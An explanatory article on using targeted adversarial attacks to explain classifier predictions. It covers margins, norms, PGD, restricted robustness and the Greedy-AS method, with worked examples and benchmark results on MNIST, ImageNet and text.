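# Targeted adversarial attacks as explanations: finding the input features that would move a classifier to a chosen class

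## What does a targeted attack ask of a classifier, and why use it to explain a prediction?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as assigning an image of a handwritten numeral to one of the ten digits. An adversarial attack is a search for a small change to an input that makes the classifier assign it to a different class. In a targeted attack, the person running the search chooses that class in advance. Researchers devised these attacks to study how neural networks fail, and much of the later work has concerned security. A smaller body of research uses the same searches to explain predictions. If the search has to brighten certain pixels before the classifier labels a handwritten 7 as a 9, those pixels may explain why the classifier labeled the original image a 7 rather than a 9.

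### Scores, margins and distances

Suppose the 7 comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on black. The image has 28 rows of 28 pixels, so the model receives a list x of 784 brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The entries of x are the input's features. In other applications, the features would be the words of a review or the columns of a table.

From x the network computes one raw score, or logit, for each class. A last operation, the softmax, rescales the ten scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which users of the model treat as probabilities. The prediction f(x) is the class with the highest one. Write y for the class that the model now predicts, t for some other class, and z_y(x) and z_t(x) for their scores. The margin is the difference between them:

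margin = z_y(x) − z_t(x)

If the 7 gets a score of 12 for "7", 9 for "9" and 4 for "2", its margin is 3 against "9" and 8 against "2". As long as the model predicts "7", no margin is negative. Once the margin against "9" drops below zero, the model predicts "9" unless a third class scores even higher. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the predicted class changes. On the part between the 7s and the 9s, the two scores are equal, so the margin is zero.

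An attack tries to move the input across that boundary by adding a small perturbation δ, a list of 784 changes, one per pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three widely used measures of how small a perturbation is. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel.

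The ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Turning three pixels from black to white has an ℓ0 norm of 3, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives norms of 784, 2.8 and 0.1. The first perturbation is therefore smaller by ℓ0 and ℓ2 but ten times larger by ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner don't choose a best norm, arguing that none matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. The choice also affects the explanation, because an attack that keeps ℓ0 low produces a short list of altered features, while an attack under an ℓ∞ limit can change every pixel.

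### The two attack problems

An untargeted attack accepts any class other than y:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

A targeted attack accepts only t:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

In both kinds of attack, x + δ must be a valid input, so for an image every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest targeted perturbation across all classes except y. An untargeted attack therefore also ends at a particular class, but the attacker doesn't choose which one.

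An attack that only lowers the probability of the right answer can produce an uninteresting mistake. In ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes, many of them similar, such an attack might only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) therefore added a targeted attack that aims for the class the model considers least likely, so that a dog might be classified as an airplane. The effort an attack needs also varies with the target, so Carlini and Wagner reported separate results for the easiest target, the hardest and one chosen at random.

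### How the search works

The targeted problem dates back to the paper that coined the term "adversarial examples", *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). Szegedy and colleagues posed it in almost exactly the form above, with the ℓ2 norm, and looked for approximate solutions with a general-purpose optimisation routine. They altered a set of photographs almost invisibly and got AlexNet, a well-known network, to label every one an ostrich.

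In their MNIST experiments, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51 percent of them were still classified correctly. This comparison matters more for explanation because it shows that the direction of the change affects the result far more than its size, and the direction that causes errors depends on what the network computes from the pixels.

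Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a reason why such small changes suffice. If a score is a weighted sum of n features, with weights of average magnitude m, then shifting each feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. Each feature moves by only ε, but the total change grows with the number of features, and images have many. The paper uses this reasoning to design an attack that needs only one step and little computation. Kurakin and colleagues took many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified this repeated version as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation. They used it to test networks and to train robust ones, which keep their predictions under small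 adversarial perturbations.

PGD does not tackle the minimisation of ‖δ‖ directly. It fixes a permitted size ε and tries to make the model as confident in t as it can within that limit. Its measure of failure is the loss for class t, L(x, t) = −log p_t(x), where p_t is the softmax probability of t. The loss is large when the model gives t almost no probability and falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1. Under an ℓ∞ limit, one targeted step is:

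x_new = Π( x_now − α · sign(∇L(x_now, t)) )

The computation begins with a single backward pass through the network, which gives the gradient ∇L, a list of 784 slopes, one for each pixel. Each slope is the rate at which the loss for t rises as that pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope. To lower the loss, the step darkens pixels with positive slopes and brightens pixels with negative slopes, each by the step size α.

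The projection Π then moves any pixel value outside the permitted region back to the nearest permitted value. For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.30, ε is 0.10, α is 0.04, and every step brightens the pixel. Its value goes to 0.34, then 0.38, then 0.42, which is more than ε from the starting value, so the projection returns it to 0.40. The projection also keeps every value between 0 and 1. The program then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats the step until the model predicts t or no steps remain.

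The untargeted version changes the minus sign to a plus and replaces the loss for t with the loss for y, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes for the one-step attack. This increases the loss for y without specifying which other class the classifier should predict.

The gradient of −log p_t equals the sum, over all classes i, of p_i · (∇z_i − ∇z_t). While p_7 is close to 1, the other terms are close to 0, so the sum is approximately ∇z_7 − ∇z_9, the gradient of the margin z_7 − z_9. The early steps of the attack therefore change pixels according to their effect on that margin. If a third class, say 4, gains probability, its term grows and later steps also reduce the margin between 4 and 9.

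None of this guarantees success, as Kurakin and colleagues point out about their own methods. When PGD does reach t, the perturbation it finds may not be the smallest that would work, so it gives only an upper limit. When PGD fails, a successful perturbation may still exist. An experiment by Mądry and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. They restarted untargeted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

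### From fooling a model to explaining it

A security researcher wants to know whether an attacker can fool the model, and how easily, but has little interest in which pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change too small to see. The attack reveals a serious weakness, but it is nearly useless as an explanation because an attack that may alter every pixel doesn't single out any of them.

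Someone who wants an explanation asks instead which features the attack had to change. The mathematics can stay almost the same, with different constraints. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) uses closely related algorithms for both purposes. To fool a network, the method searches for one perturbation that makes the network assign a whole category of objects to a chosen class, without affecting how it classifies other categories. To explain the network, the method drops the limit to one category, starts from a seed image and lets the perturbation build up patterns that the network associates with the target class. These patterns show what the network associates with a class in general, but explaining a single prediction requires an answer about that particular input.

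Two established kinds of explanation concern single inputs. The first, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its share in the prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) phrase the question it answers as "which features mattered, and by how much?" For the 7, the result would be a heat map over the 784 pixels, usually computed from the score for "7" alone.

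A counterfactual explanation is an altered input, close to the original, for which the model gives a different outcome. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks on explanations, defines it similarly. The difference between the two inputs explains the original outcome. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn that they would have been approved with a higher income.

A successful targeted attack has the outward form of a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) notes that for undefended models the change is often imperceptible noise, and researchers dispute whether an attack of that kind counts as a counterfactual.

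### Why y rather than t?

The case for choosing a target comes from research on how people explain things to one another. A central finding in Tim Miller's survey of that research, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why P happened usually wants to know why P happened rather than Q, even if they don't mention Q. Philosophers call P the fact and Q the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one when the foil is switching on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

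Classifiers behave similarly, and the same survey contains a toy table of arthropods that makes the point without any neural network.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

Suppose a program matches an animal against these rows and reports a fly. It reports a fly rather than a beetle because the animal has five eyes, and a targeted attack toward "beetle" would need to change only that entry. It reports a fly rather than a bee because the animal has no stinger and two wings, and an attack toward "bee" would change those entries and leave the eyes alone. The two explanations have no feature in common. The six legs are in neither explanation, though any full description of a fly would include them and they help separate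 it from a spider.

The margin works the same way in a neural network. Image features that raise z_y and z_t equally cancel in the subtraction, so which features cancel depends on the choice of t. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, observed this in an ImageNet classifier. Without attacking it, they extracted ten visual concepts from its internal activations for beagles and calculated how much each contributed to the margin between "beagle" and another breed. One concept that was important for beagles in general contributed much less to the margin over the English foxhound, a similar-looking hound, and more to the margin over the Rhodesian ridgeback. Another of the ten favoured the foxhound. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the concepts their method ranked highest moved the margin more than removing random ones. The method's advantage over an ordinary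 single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favour the rival class.

Explaining why a classifier scored class P above class Q is a smaller task than explaining everything that goes into the two scores, because it requires accounting only for the margin between them. Some philosophers have doubted that such contrastive questions are distinct from ordinary ones. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, recounts Dennis Temple's objection that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" Peter Lipton replied that answering the second question requires a complete explanation of P and another of the absence of Q, while someone who asks the first wants only the difference between the two cases.

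Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber hold that some why-questions, those asked out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, have no foil. A targeted attack does little to answer these questions. An untargeted attack doesn't solve the problem, because it contrasts y with whichever class is nearest under the chosen norm, a foil the asker never had in mind.

The pixels that matter in explaining a handwritten 7 change with the foil, the class it is compared with. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) restricted the attack to chosen sets of pixels. They asked why their network did not read a 7 as a 9, and then why it did not read it as a 2. For the 9, the important pixels are at the upper left, in a black area where adding white would close the top of the figure into a loop. For the 2, they are at the lower right, where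 a horizontal stroke would give the 7 the foot of a 2.

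## How does an attack limited to some features show which ones matter?

Many attribution methods would give the black pixels at the upper left of the 7 an importance of exactly zero, even though turning them white produces something close to a 9. Hsieh and colleagues blame this on the methods' shared practice of judging a feature by removing it. Their method keeps the feature and lets an attack change its value.

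### What goes wrong when a method removes a feature

A network built for 784 pixel values can't run on 783, and no pixel value means "missing". Most methods therefore remove a pixel by overwriting it with a reference value, or baseline, commonly black for images. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) still uses this approach in its experiments, where each test input keeps some features of the example under study and takes the rest from a single baseline point.

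The problem is easiest to see in integrated gradients, a widely used attribution method. Let x′ be the reference input. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to x, averages the slope of the class score for each feature along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

attribution of feature i = (x_i − x′_i) · (average slope for feature i)

If the feature already has the reference value, the first factor is zero, so the attribution is zero whatever the slope. A classifier might recognise a black dog entirely by its coat, but with a black reference, every fully black pixel of that coat gets an attribution of zero. Hsieh and colleagues prove this for any attribution that multiplies the difference from the reference by something else. These also include DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), two methods that pass a score backwards through the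 network.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, have the same weakness. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the score across combinations of the other features. If the reference is black, restoring a black pixel never changes the score, so its Shapley value is zero.

Changing the reference only changes which features wrongly appear unimportant. In *Don't Lie to Me!*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of gray masks, which make gray pixels look unimportant. Averaging LRP over many references gives zero to any feature that equals the average reference. A generative model could instead supply plausible replacement values, but its errors would then affect the explanation, and some fields have no accurate generative model.

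The scaling of pixel values can determine whether an explanation includes the background. Hsieh and colleagues recount that LRP highlighted parts of the black background in MNIST when researchers had rescaled the images to an average pixel value of zero, which gave black a nonzero value. When pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, black was 0 and the background disappeared from the explanation.

Two standard tests of explanations are biased against features that already equal the test's reference values. The deletion test replaces the features an explanation ranks as important with reference values, and a larger fall in the class score counts as a better result. The insertion test starts from an image made up entirely of reference values and restores the important features, and a larger rise counts as better. Replacing or restoring a pixel that already equals the reference changes nothing, so naming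 it can't improve either result, however much it matters. Hsieh and colleagues ran the insertion test on MNIST for nine pixel rankings, one of them random. Integrated gradients, which itself used a black reference, came first when the test's reference was black and fifth when it was white.

### Restricted robustness

The alternative is to measure how far an attack has to move a chosen set of features before the prediction changes. Let N be the set of all features and S a set of features that the attack may change. The restricted robustness of S is:

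r(S) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ_i = 0 for every feature i outside S

This is the untargeted attack problem with the added constraint that features outside S keep their current values. Hsieh and colleagues use the ℓ2 norm in most of their experiments. If no permitted change to the features in S alters the prediction, r(S) is infinite.

Suppose an explanation names S as the relevant features. Two tests follow, and they use the set in opposite ways.

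The freeing test lets the attack change only the features in S. If those features matter, a small change to them should be enough to alter the prediction, so a lower r(S) is better.

The fixing test holds the features in S at their present values and lets the attack change all the others, N∖S. If the prediction depends mainly on S, changing the others should have little effect on it, so a higher r(N∖S) indicates a better choice of S.

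In their conference slides, Hsieh and colleagues connect these tests with necessity and sufficiency. A low r(S) suggests that the present values of S are necessary for the prediction, because a small change to them can overturn it. A high r(N∖S) suggests that those values are sufficient, at least against changes to the other features smaller than r(N∖S).

Both scores improve automatically as S grows. Letting an attack change more pixels never increases the perturbation it needs, since the extra pixels can stay unchanged, and restricting it to fewer never decreases that perturbation. A fair comparison therefore has to fix the number of features. Hsieh and colleagues rank features by importance, take the top 5 percent, 10 percent and so on up to 45 percent, plot each score against the size of the set, and summarise the curve by the area under it. This works for any attribution method, because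 every attribution produces a ranking.

With an attack, black pixels can also count as relevant. The attack can brighten a pixel at 0 or darken a pixel at 1, and the pixel's score depends on how the change affects the prediction. The slides give the example of a handwritten 1 with a black area that would turn it into a 7 if it became white. That area is irrelevant when the reference is black, but an attack can find it.

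Hsieh and colleagues say that their tests reduce the bias of reference values, but the tests don't eliminate it. The permitted range still limits pixels differently depending on their starting values, because a black pixel can't get any darker. The choice of norm also determines which changes count as equally large. The fixing test assumes that perturbing irrelevant features has little effect, which is doubtful for networks that can be fooled by a faint change across the whole image.

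### Aiming the restricted attack at a class

The targeted version replaces "any class other than y" with t:

r_t(S) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t and δ_i = 0 for every feature i outside S

The untargeted r(S) depends only on the nearest rival class, so the feature set that does best in the untargeted test may have little to do with the target class t.

The features that separate y from t can now be defined in two ways. They could be the set S that minimises r_t(S), which brings t closest when the attack can change only the features in S. Or they could be the set S that maximises r_t(N∖S), which keeps t farthest away when the attack cannot change the features in S.

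An invented classifier with three input pixels shows how much the answers can differ. The pixels a, b and c all start at 0 (black), and the model predicts y. It switches to t if a rises to at least 0.3 and b to at least 0.4, or if c rises to at least 0.9. The smallest change to a and b that switches the prediction has an ℓ2 norm of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the smallest change to c alone that does so has a norm of 0.9.

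| Set S | Cost of reaching t if only S may change (lower is better) | Cost of reaching t if S must stay fixed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| a | impossible | 0.9 |
| b | impossible | 0.9 |
| c | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| a and c | 0.9 | impossible |
| b and c | 0.9 | impossible |

If the explanation may name only one pixel, the freeing test selects c, because only c can reach t by itself. The fixing test selects a or b, because holding either one black blocks the easier attack, which needs both. If the explanation may name two pixels, the freeing test selects a and b, while the fixing test selects c and one of the others, which makes t unreachable. The freed set shows the easiest way to reach t, whereas the fixed set has to block every easy way, including those the best attack doesn't use.

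Hsieh and colleagues never state which of the two scores they optimised to make the targeted images, so it is unclear which kind of set a targeted heat map shows. Their abstract distinguishes features that give a prediction robust support from features that contrast it with a target class, and the second description fits the freeing test better. Their comments on the images also suggest the freeing test, because they describe what the digit would become if someone changed the highlighted pixels. But a reader can't safely infer from the images that the smallest change that reaches the target class alters only the highlighted pixels, or that holding those pixels fixed would stop an attack from reaching it.

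EVA, a method by Fel and colleagues, takes the fixing approach. It calculates a bound on how far the score for t could exceed the score for y under any perturbation up to a given size. It then recalculates the bound with a group of pixels held fixed, and the fall in the bound is the importance of that group. EVA gets the bound from a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output, instead of from an attack.

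### Features that matter by being absent

A doctor may diagnose a cold rather than flu partly because the patient has no fever. In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) used this kind of reason to explain neural networks' classifications. Their explanations give a minimal set of features whose presence is sufficient to justify a classification, and a minimal set whose absence is necessary, called pertinent negatives. They tried the method on MNIST, records of procurement fraud and measurements of brain activity.

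The restricted attack finds pertinent negatives without a separate procedure. In Hsieh and colleagues' untargeted examples, the explanation of a 1 includes black pixels to its left, where white would make it a 4 or a 7. The explanation of a 9 includes white pixels on the lower part of its loop, whose removal would leave a 7. Filling a gap and erasing a stroke are both changes in pixel values, so the same ranking can include both kinds of pixel.

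An absent feature is easier to interpret when the attack has a target class. Hsieh and colleagues explain why their network classifies a 2 as a 2 and not a 0 by highlighting the gap on the left, which a 0 would fill, and the tail on the right, which a 0 would lack. When the target is 7, they instead highlight a stroke at the lower left that would have to disappear. The LRP explanation of the same 2 hardly changes between the two targets. Hsieh and colleagues also object that Dhurandhar and colleagues designed their method for binary inputs, and that a later method by Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars highlights absent features without linking them to a particular target class.

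A set of features doesn't show whether each one has to increase or decrease to change the classification. On MNIST, readers can usually infer the direction, because black pixels can only brighten and fully white ones can only darken. In a color photograph, most values can move either way, so Fel and colleagues run the targeted calculation twice, once with perturbations that only raise pixel values and once with perturbations that only lower them.

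### Measuring the robustness of one set

Computing r(S) exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with PGD, modified to change only the features in S.

After each step, the projection now also resets the change to zero on every feature outside S. If the ℓ2 norm of the remaining perturbation exceeds the size limit, the projection scales all the changes down by the same factor. For example, with a limit of 0.5, changes of 0.6 and 0.8 to two pixels have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so they become 0.3 and 0.4. Hsieh and colleagues run 100 steps with a step size of 1.0, chosen to get the tightest estimate most efficiently.

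PGD needs a size limit in advance, so a binary search over limits estimates r(S), the smallest limit at which an attack can succeed. Suppose the search begins between 0 and 4. It tries 2, and the attack succeeds. It tries 1, and the attack fails. It then tries 1.5, halfway between the failure and the success, and keeps halving the interval until the estimate is precise enough. The result is the smallest limit at which PGD found a perturbation that worked.

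Like any PGD result, that number is only an upper limit. In the freeing test, an overestimate makes S look less important than it is, so a low score is trustworthy because someone can inspect the altered input and confirm that the prediction changed. In the fixing test, S may look better than it is because PGD missed a perturbation that would change the prediction. Fel and colleagues stress that such misses are not unusual. Verifiers underestimate the number instead, which is safe for the fixing test, but Hsieh and colleagues judged them too slow and often too imprecise for their purpose.

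### Choosing the set one feature at a time

Measuring one set of features is easier than finding the best set of a given size, which an explanation also requires. There are more than 10^168 ways to choose 157 of the 784 pixels (about 20 percent) in an MNIST image.

Hsieh and colleagues describe the search in the fixing test as a game between an explainer and an attacker. The explainer picks which features to hold fixed so that the smallest successful perturbation is as large as possible, and the attacker looks for that smallest perturbation. In the freeing test, both sides aim for a small perturbation.

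The simplest approximation is greedy selection. The program starts with an empty set, measures the effect of adding each feature separately, keeps the one with the best result, and repeats. On MNIST, that takes 784 measurements for the first choice, 783 for the second, and so on.

Greedy selection goes wrong when features matter only in combination. In the three-pixel example, the freeing test gives no credit to a or b alone, so the program picks c, which requires a change of size 0.9. Adding a or b to c doesn't reduce that, so the program ends with a pair that still requires 0.9. It never tests a and b together, which would require only 0.5. This problem is very common in real images, because whitening a single pixel rarely turns one digit into another.

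The fixing test has a corresponding problem with features that can substitute for each other. If brightening either of two neighboring pixels by the same amount would produce the target class, holding one fixed doesn't make the attack any harder, because it can brighten the other, so each pixel looks irrelevant unless both are held fixed together.

### Greedy selection with random company

The remedy that Hsieh and colleagues propose is to judge each feature in the company of others. They call it Greedy-AS, for greedy by set aggregation score. Let S now be the set chosen so far. In each round the program draws random subsets A of the features it hasn't chosen, adds each subset to S and measures the restricted robustness of the result. It then fits a linear formula to the measurements by choosing weights w and a constant k that minimise:

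the sum over subsets A of ( w · B(A) + k − r(S ∪ A) )²

B(A) is a list of zeros and ones that records which unchosen features are in A. The weight w_i is the estimated average change in robustness when feature i is added to A. In the freeing test, the program looks for the most negative weights. In the fixing test, it measures r with S and A held fixed and looks for the most positive weights.

The three-pixel example is small enough to use all eight subsets. Attacks limited to some of them can't reach t, and a regression can't use an infinite value, so suppose the search stops at size 1 and records a failure as 1. The weights in the first round are then −0.225 for a, −0.225 for b and −0.075 for c, so the program picks a or b. In the next round, the other one gets −0.45 and c gets −0.05, so the program finishes with a and b, the best pair.

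However, the result depends on the value assigned to a failed attack, which the definition of restricted robustness doesn't specify. If the search records failures as 2, the first weights are −0.475 for a and b and −0.825 for c, so the program takes c and ends with a pair that needs a perturbation of 0.9, just as plain greedy selection does. Even when Greedy-AS succeeds, its first pick, a or b, would be useless as a one-pixel explanation.

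### What the weights measure

When S is empty and the regression uses every possible subset, the weight of feature i is its Banzhaf value. John Banzhaf introduced the measure in the 1960s in an analysis of weighted voting, and it can be applied to any rule v that assigns a number to each subset of n players:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2^(n−1)) · the sum, over all subsets A without i, of [ v(A with i added) − v(A) ]

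A voter's Banzhaf value is how often joining a coalition turns its defeat into victory. A pixel's Banzhaf value is the average change in restricted robustness from letting the attack use that pixel too, with every set of other pixels weighted equally. The better-known Shapley value averages the same changes but gives every set size the same total weight.

Hsieh and colleagues credit the link between this average and linear regression to a 1992 result by Hammer and Holzman. According to *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024), that result covers only rules whose output is 0 or 1 and never falls as the subset grows. It would therefore not cover restricted robustness, which is a distance. *Kernel Banzhaf* proves the link for any rule that assigns a real number to each subset.

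Their proof shows why such a simple regression works. It codes a feature's presence as +½ and its absence as −½. Any two features have the same code in half of the 2^n subsets and opposite codes in the other half, so the products of their codes add up to zero. Each weight can therefore be calculated separately, as the average of v over the subsets that contain i minus its average over those that don't. Pairing each subset that lacks i with the same subset plus i turns this difference into the Banzhaf formula. Hsieh and colleagues use ones and zeros instead, which changes the constant k but not the weights.

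Attacking all 2^784 subsets of MNIST pixels is infeasible, so Hsieh and colleagues sample 5,000 per regression, or about six per pixel. Liu and colleagues used 20 per feature in the main tests of their estimator. They also show that their guarantee on the error weakens as v departs from a plain sum of separate contributions. The estimate is therefore least secure when features interact strongly, which is the situation Greedy-AS was meant to handle.

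Counting every subset equally also means that, in the first round, a pixel's weight reflects what it adds when the attack can already use about half the image, because about 95 percent of all subsets of 784 pixels contain between 364 and 420 of them. An explanation usually names far fewer pixels than half the image.

Hsieh and colleagues give a related reason for repeating the regression. A single regression counts interactions among all features equally, although only interactions with the most important features matter for the final set. After each round, the chosen features belong to every subset tested, so their interactions with the remaining candidates always count. But a typical subset still leaves about half of the unchosen pixels free, so repetition only partly corrects the problem. Greedy-AS, which repeats the regression, still scored better than both plain greedy selection and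 a single regression on MNIST and ImageNet.

To save time, each round adds the best-scoring 5 percent of the features instead of a single feature. On MNIST that is about 39 pixels, and four rounds produce the top 20 percent that the published heat maps show. The program doesn't recalculate the weights within a round, so it can add a whole group of interchangeable pixels when a few would be enough.

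For text, the features are words, and the network receives each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Freeing a word lets the attack change all the numbers in its embedding, and fixing the word keeps them all unchanged. A sentence has few words to choose from, and Hsieh and colleagues found that plain greedy selection behaved much like Greedy-AS on text. The changed numbers need not correspond to any real word, so the attack can show that a word matters without finding another word that would change the prediction.

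The regressions account for most of the computation. Four rounds on an MNIST image require 20,000 robustness measurements, and each measurement is a binary search that runs PGD several times. Fel and colleagues estimate that this approach needs more than 50,000 attacks for a single explanation, which they consider a severe obstacle to using it outside research.

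## How well has the method been shown to work?

Hsieh and colleagues tested Greedy-AS on MNIST digits, ImageNet photographs and sentences from the question-and-answer site Yahoo! Answers. Their MNIST network was 99 percent accurate. For ImageNet they used a pretrained ResNet, a common design for classifying photographs. Their text classifier, which sorts sentences into ten topics such as science and health, was 71 percent accurate. Each score is an average over 100 random examples.

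The experiments compared Greedy-AS with eight other rankings. The plain gradient method ranks features by the slope of the class score. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, used a reference of zero, while expected gradients averages over many references. Leave-one-out overwrites one feature at a time. Black-box meaningful perturbation (BBMP), used only on images, looks for a mask that hides the evidence for the class. CFX ranks the features that change in a nearby counterfactual. The eighth ranking was random.

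### Scores on the measure it optimises

The main scores are areas under the curve for the fixing and freeing tests, with sets of 5 to 45 percent of the pixels.

| Ranking | MNIST, fixing (higher is better) | MNIST, freeing (lower is better) | ImageNet, fixing (higher is better) | ImageNet, freeing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 |
| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 |
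| Gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 |
| BBMP | 78.58 | 176.61 | 21.56 | 158.01 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 |
| CFX | 69.88 | 102.81 | 27.12 | 46.10 |
| Random | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 |

Greedy-AS scored best in every column and in both text tests, but some of its leads are small. The curves span 40 percentage points, so dividing an area by 40 gives the average perturbation the attack needed. In the MNIST fixing test, this average is 2.45 for Greedy-AS, 2.33 for expected gradients and 1.61 for random pixels. The lead is larger in the ImageNet fixing test, at 17 percent over the plain gradient. But the ImageNet freeing test separates the methods poorly. Random pixels scored better than SHAP, leave-one-out and BBMP, and the attack needed only 22 percent less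 perturbation with Greedy-AS's pixels than with random ones.

Hsieh and colleagues ran significance tests against six of the methods but left out expected gradients, the closest competitor on MNIST. In the freeing test on ImageNet, Greedy-AS's lead over the plain gradient and CFX was not significant.

Greedy-AS would be expected to come first, as Hsieh and colleagues concede, because it searches for the feature sets that do well in these tests. Fel and colleagues add that the test and the method both rely on PGD. Greedy-AS picks features that PGD can exploit, and if PGD misses an easy perturbation on some other set, the scoring will probably miss it too. The plain gradient's close result is more surprising, since researchers usually treat it as a crude baseline. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the gradient does well because it uses no reference value.

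### Insertion and deletion

The insertion and deletion tests are a better check because Greedy-AS doesn't optimise them directly. Hsieh and colleagues first ran them with random reference values. On MNIST, Greedy-AS had the best score on both tests, with 270.75 against 228.64 for expected gradients on insertion (higher is better) and 94.24 against 113.21 on deletion (lower is better). On ImageNet, it had the best insertion score, but SHAP had a much better deletion score, 143.27 against 219.52.

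They then repeated the tests with five fixed reference values. Greedy-AS ranked as follows among the nine methods:

| Reference value | MNIST insertion | MNIST deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Greedy-AS does worst when the reference is zero, which favours methods that use zero themselves. With that reference, integrated gradients scores 802.57 on MNIST insertion, against 502.32 for Greedy-AS, and leave-one-out and SHAP also beat Greedy-AS. On text, Greedy-AS ranks first in both tests with random word vectors but third in both with zeros. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that Greedy-AS is consistently among the best, which is fair except for MNIST deletion with a black reference, where five methods beat it.

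They also argue that a method that does well on restricted robustness should do well on insertion and deletion. An adversarial perturbation is the worst case, so a prediction that withstands it should also withstand replacement by reference values. This holds only for replacements no larger than the perturbation the prediction can withstand. On MNIST that size averages 2.45 for Greedy-AS, and turning seven white pixels black is a change of √7, or about 2.65. The argument is weaker still for deletion, because a prediction that changes under one carefully chosen perturbation of a set of pixels may not change when those pixels are replaced arbitrarily.

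On ImageNet with random references, SHAP had the best deletion score but did slightly worse than a random ranking on insertion. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP found adversarial artifacts, pixels that easily disturb the network but have no meaning for a person. The same suspicion applies to Greedy-AS, which selects pixels by attacking them. They answer that the regions Greedy-AS highlights look meaningful, so this part of their argument depends on people's judgement of the pictures.

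The deletion and insertion tests often give contradictory results. In *EvalAttAI* (2023), methods that ranked best on deletion could rank worst on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers a partial explanation: deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reports that results also depend on the size of the altered patches and on whether the tester tracks the score of the predicted class or the correct class.

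### The parts of the method, and its stability

Hsieh and colleagues also tested Greedy-AS with parts removed. Plain greedy selection, without the regressions, scored 171.56 in the MNIST freeing test, fairly close to the 193.75 of a random ranking. On ImageNet it scored 58.45, slightly worse than random. This is strong evidence that testing pixels one at a time doesn't work on images. A single regression without the repeated rounds scored 83.59 on MNIST, almost as good as the full method's 82.81. Repeating the rounds mattered much more in the fixing test, where it raised the score from 86.37 to 98.01.

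Hsieh and colleagues also tested whether the explanations depend on what the network has learned. Some methods produce similar heat maps for a trained network and one with randomized weights, which suggests that they mostly trace the outlines in the image. The test replaced the last layer's weights with random values and compared the pixel rankings before and after. The rank correlation for Greedy-AS was 0.18, lower than for the plain gradient (0.30) and leave-one-out (0.49) but slightly higher than for BBMP (0.17) and SHAP (0.11). A low correlation is necessary but is only weak evidence, because a method that picked new random pixels every time would score about zero.

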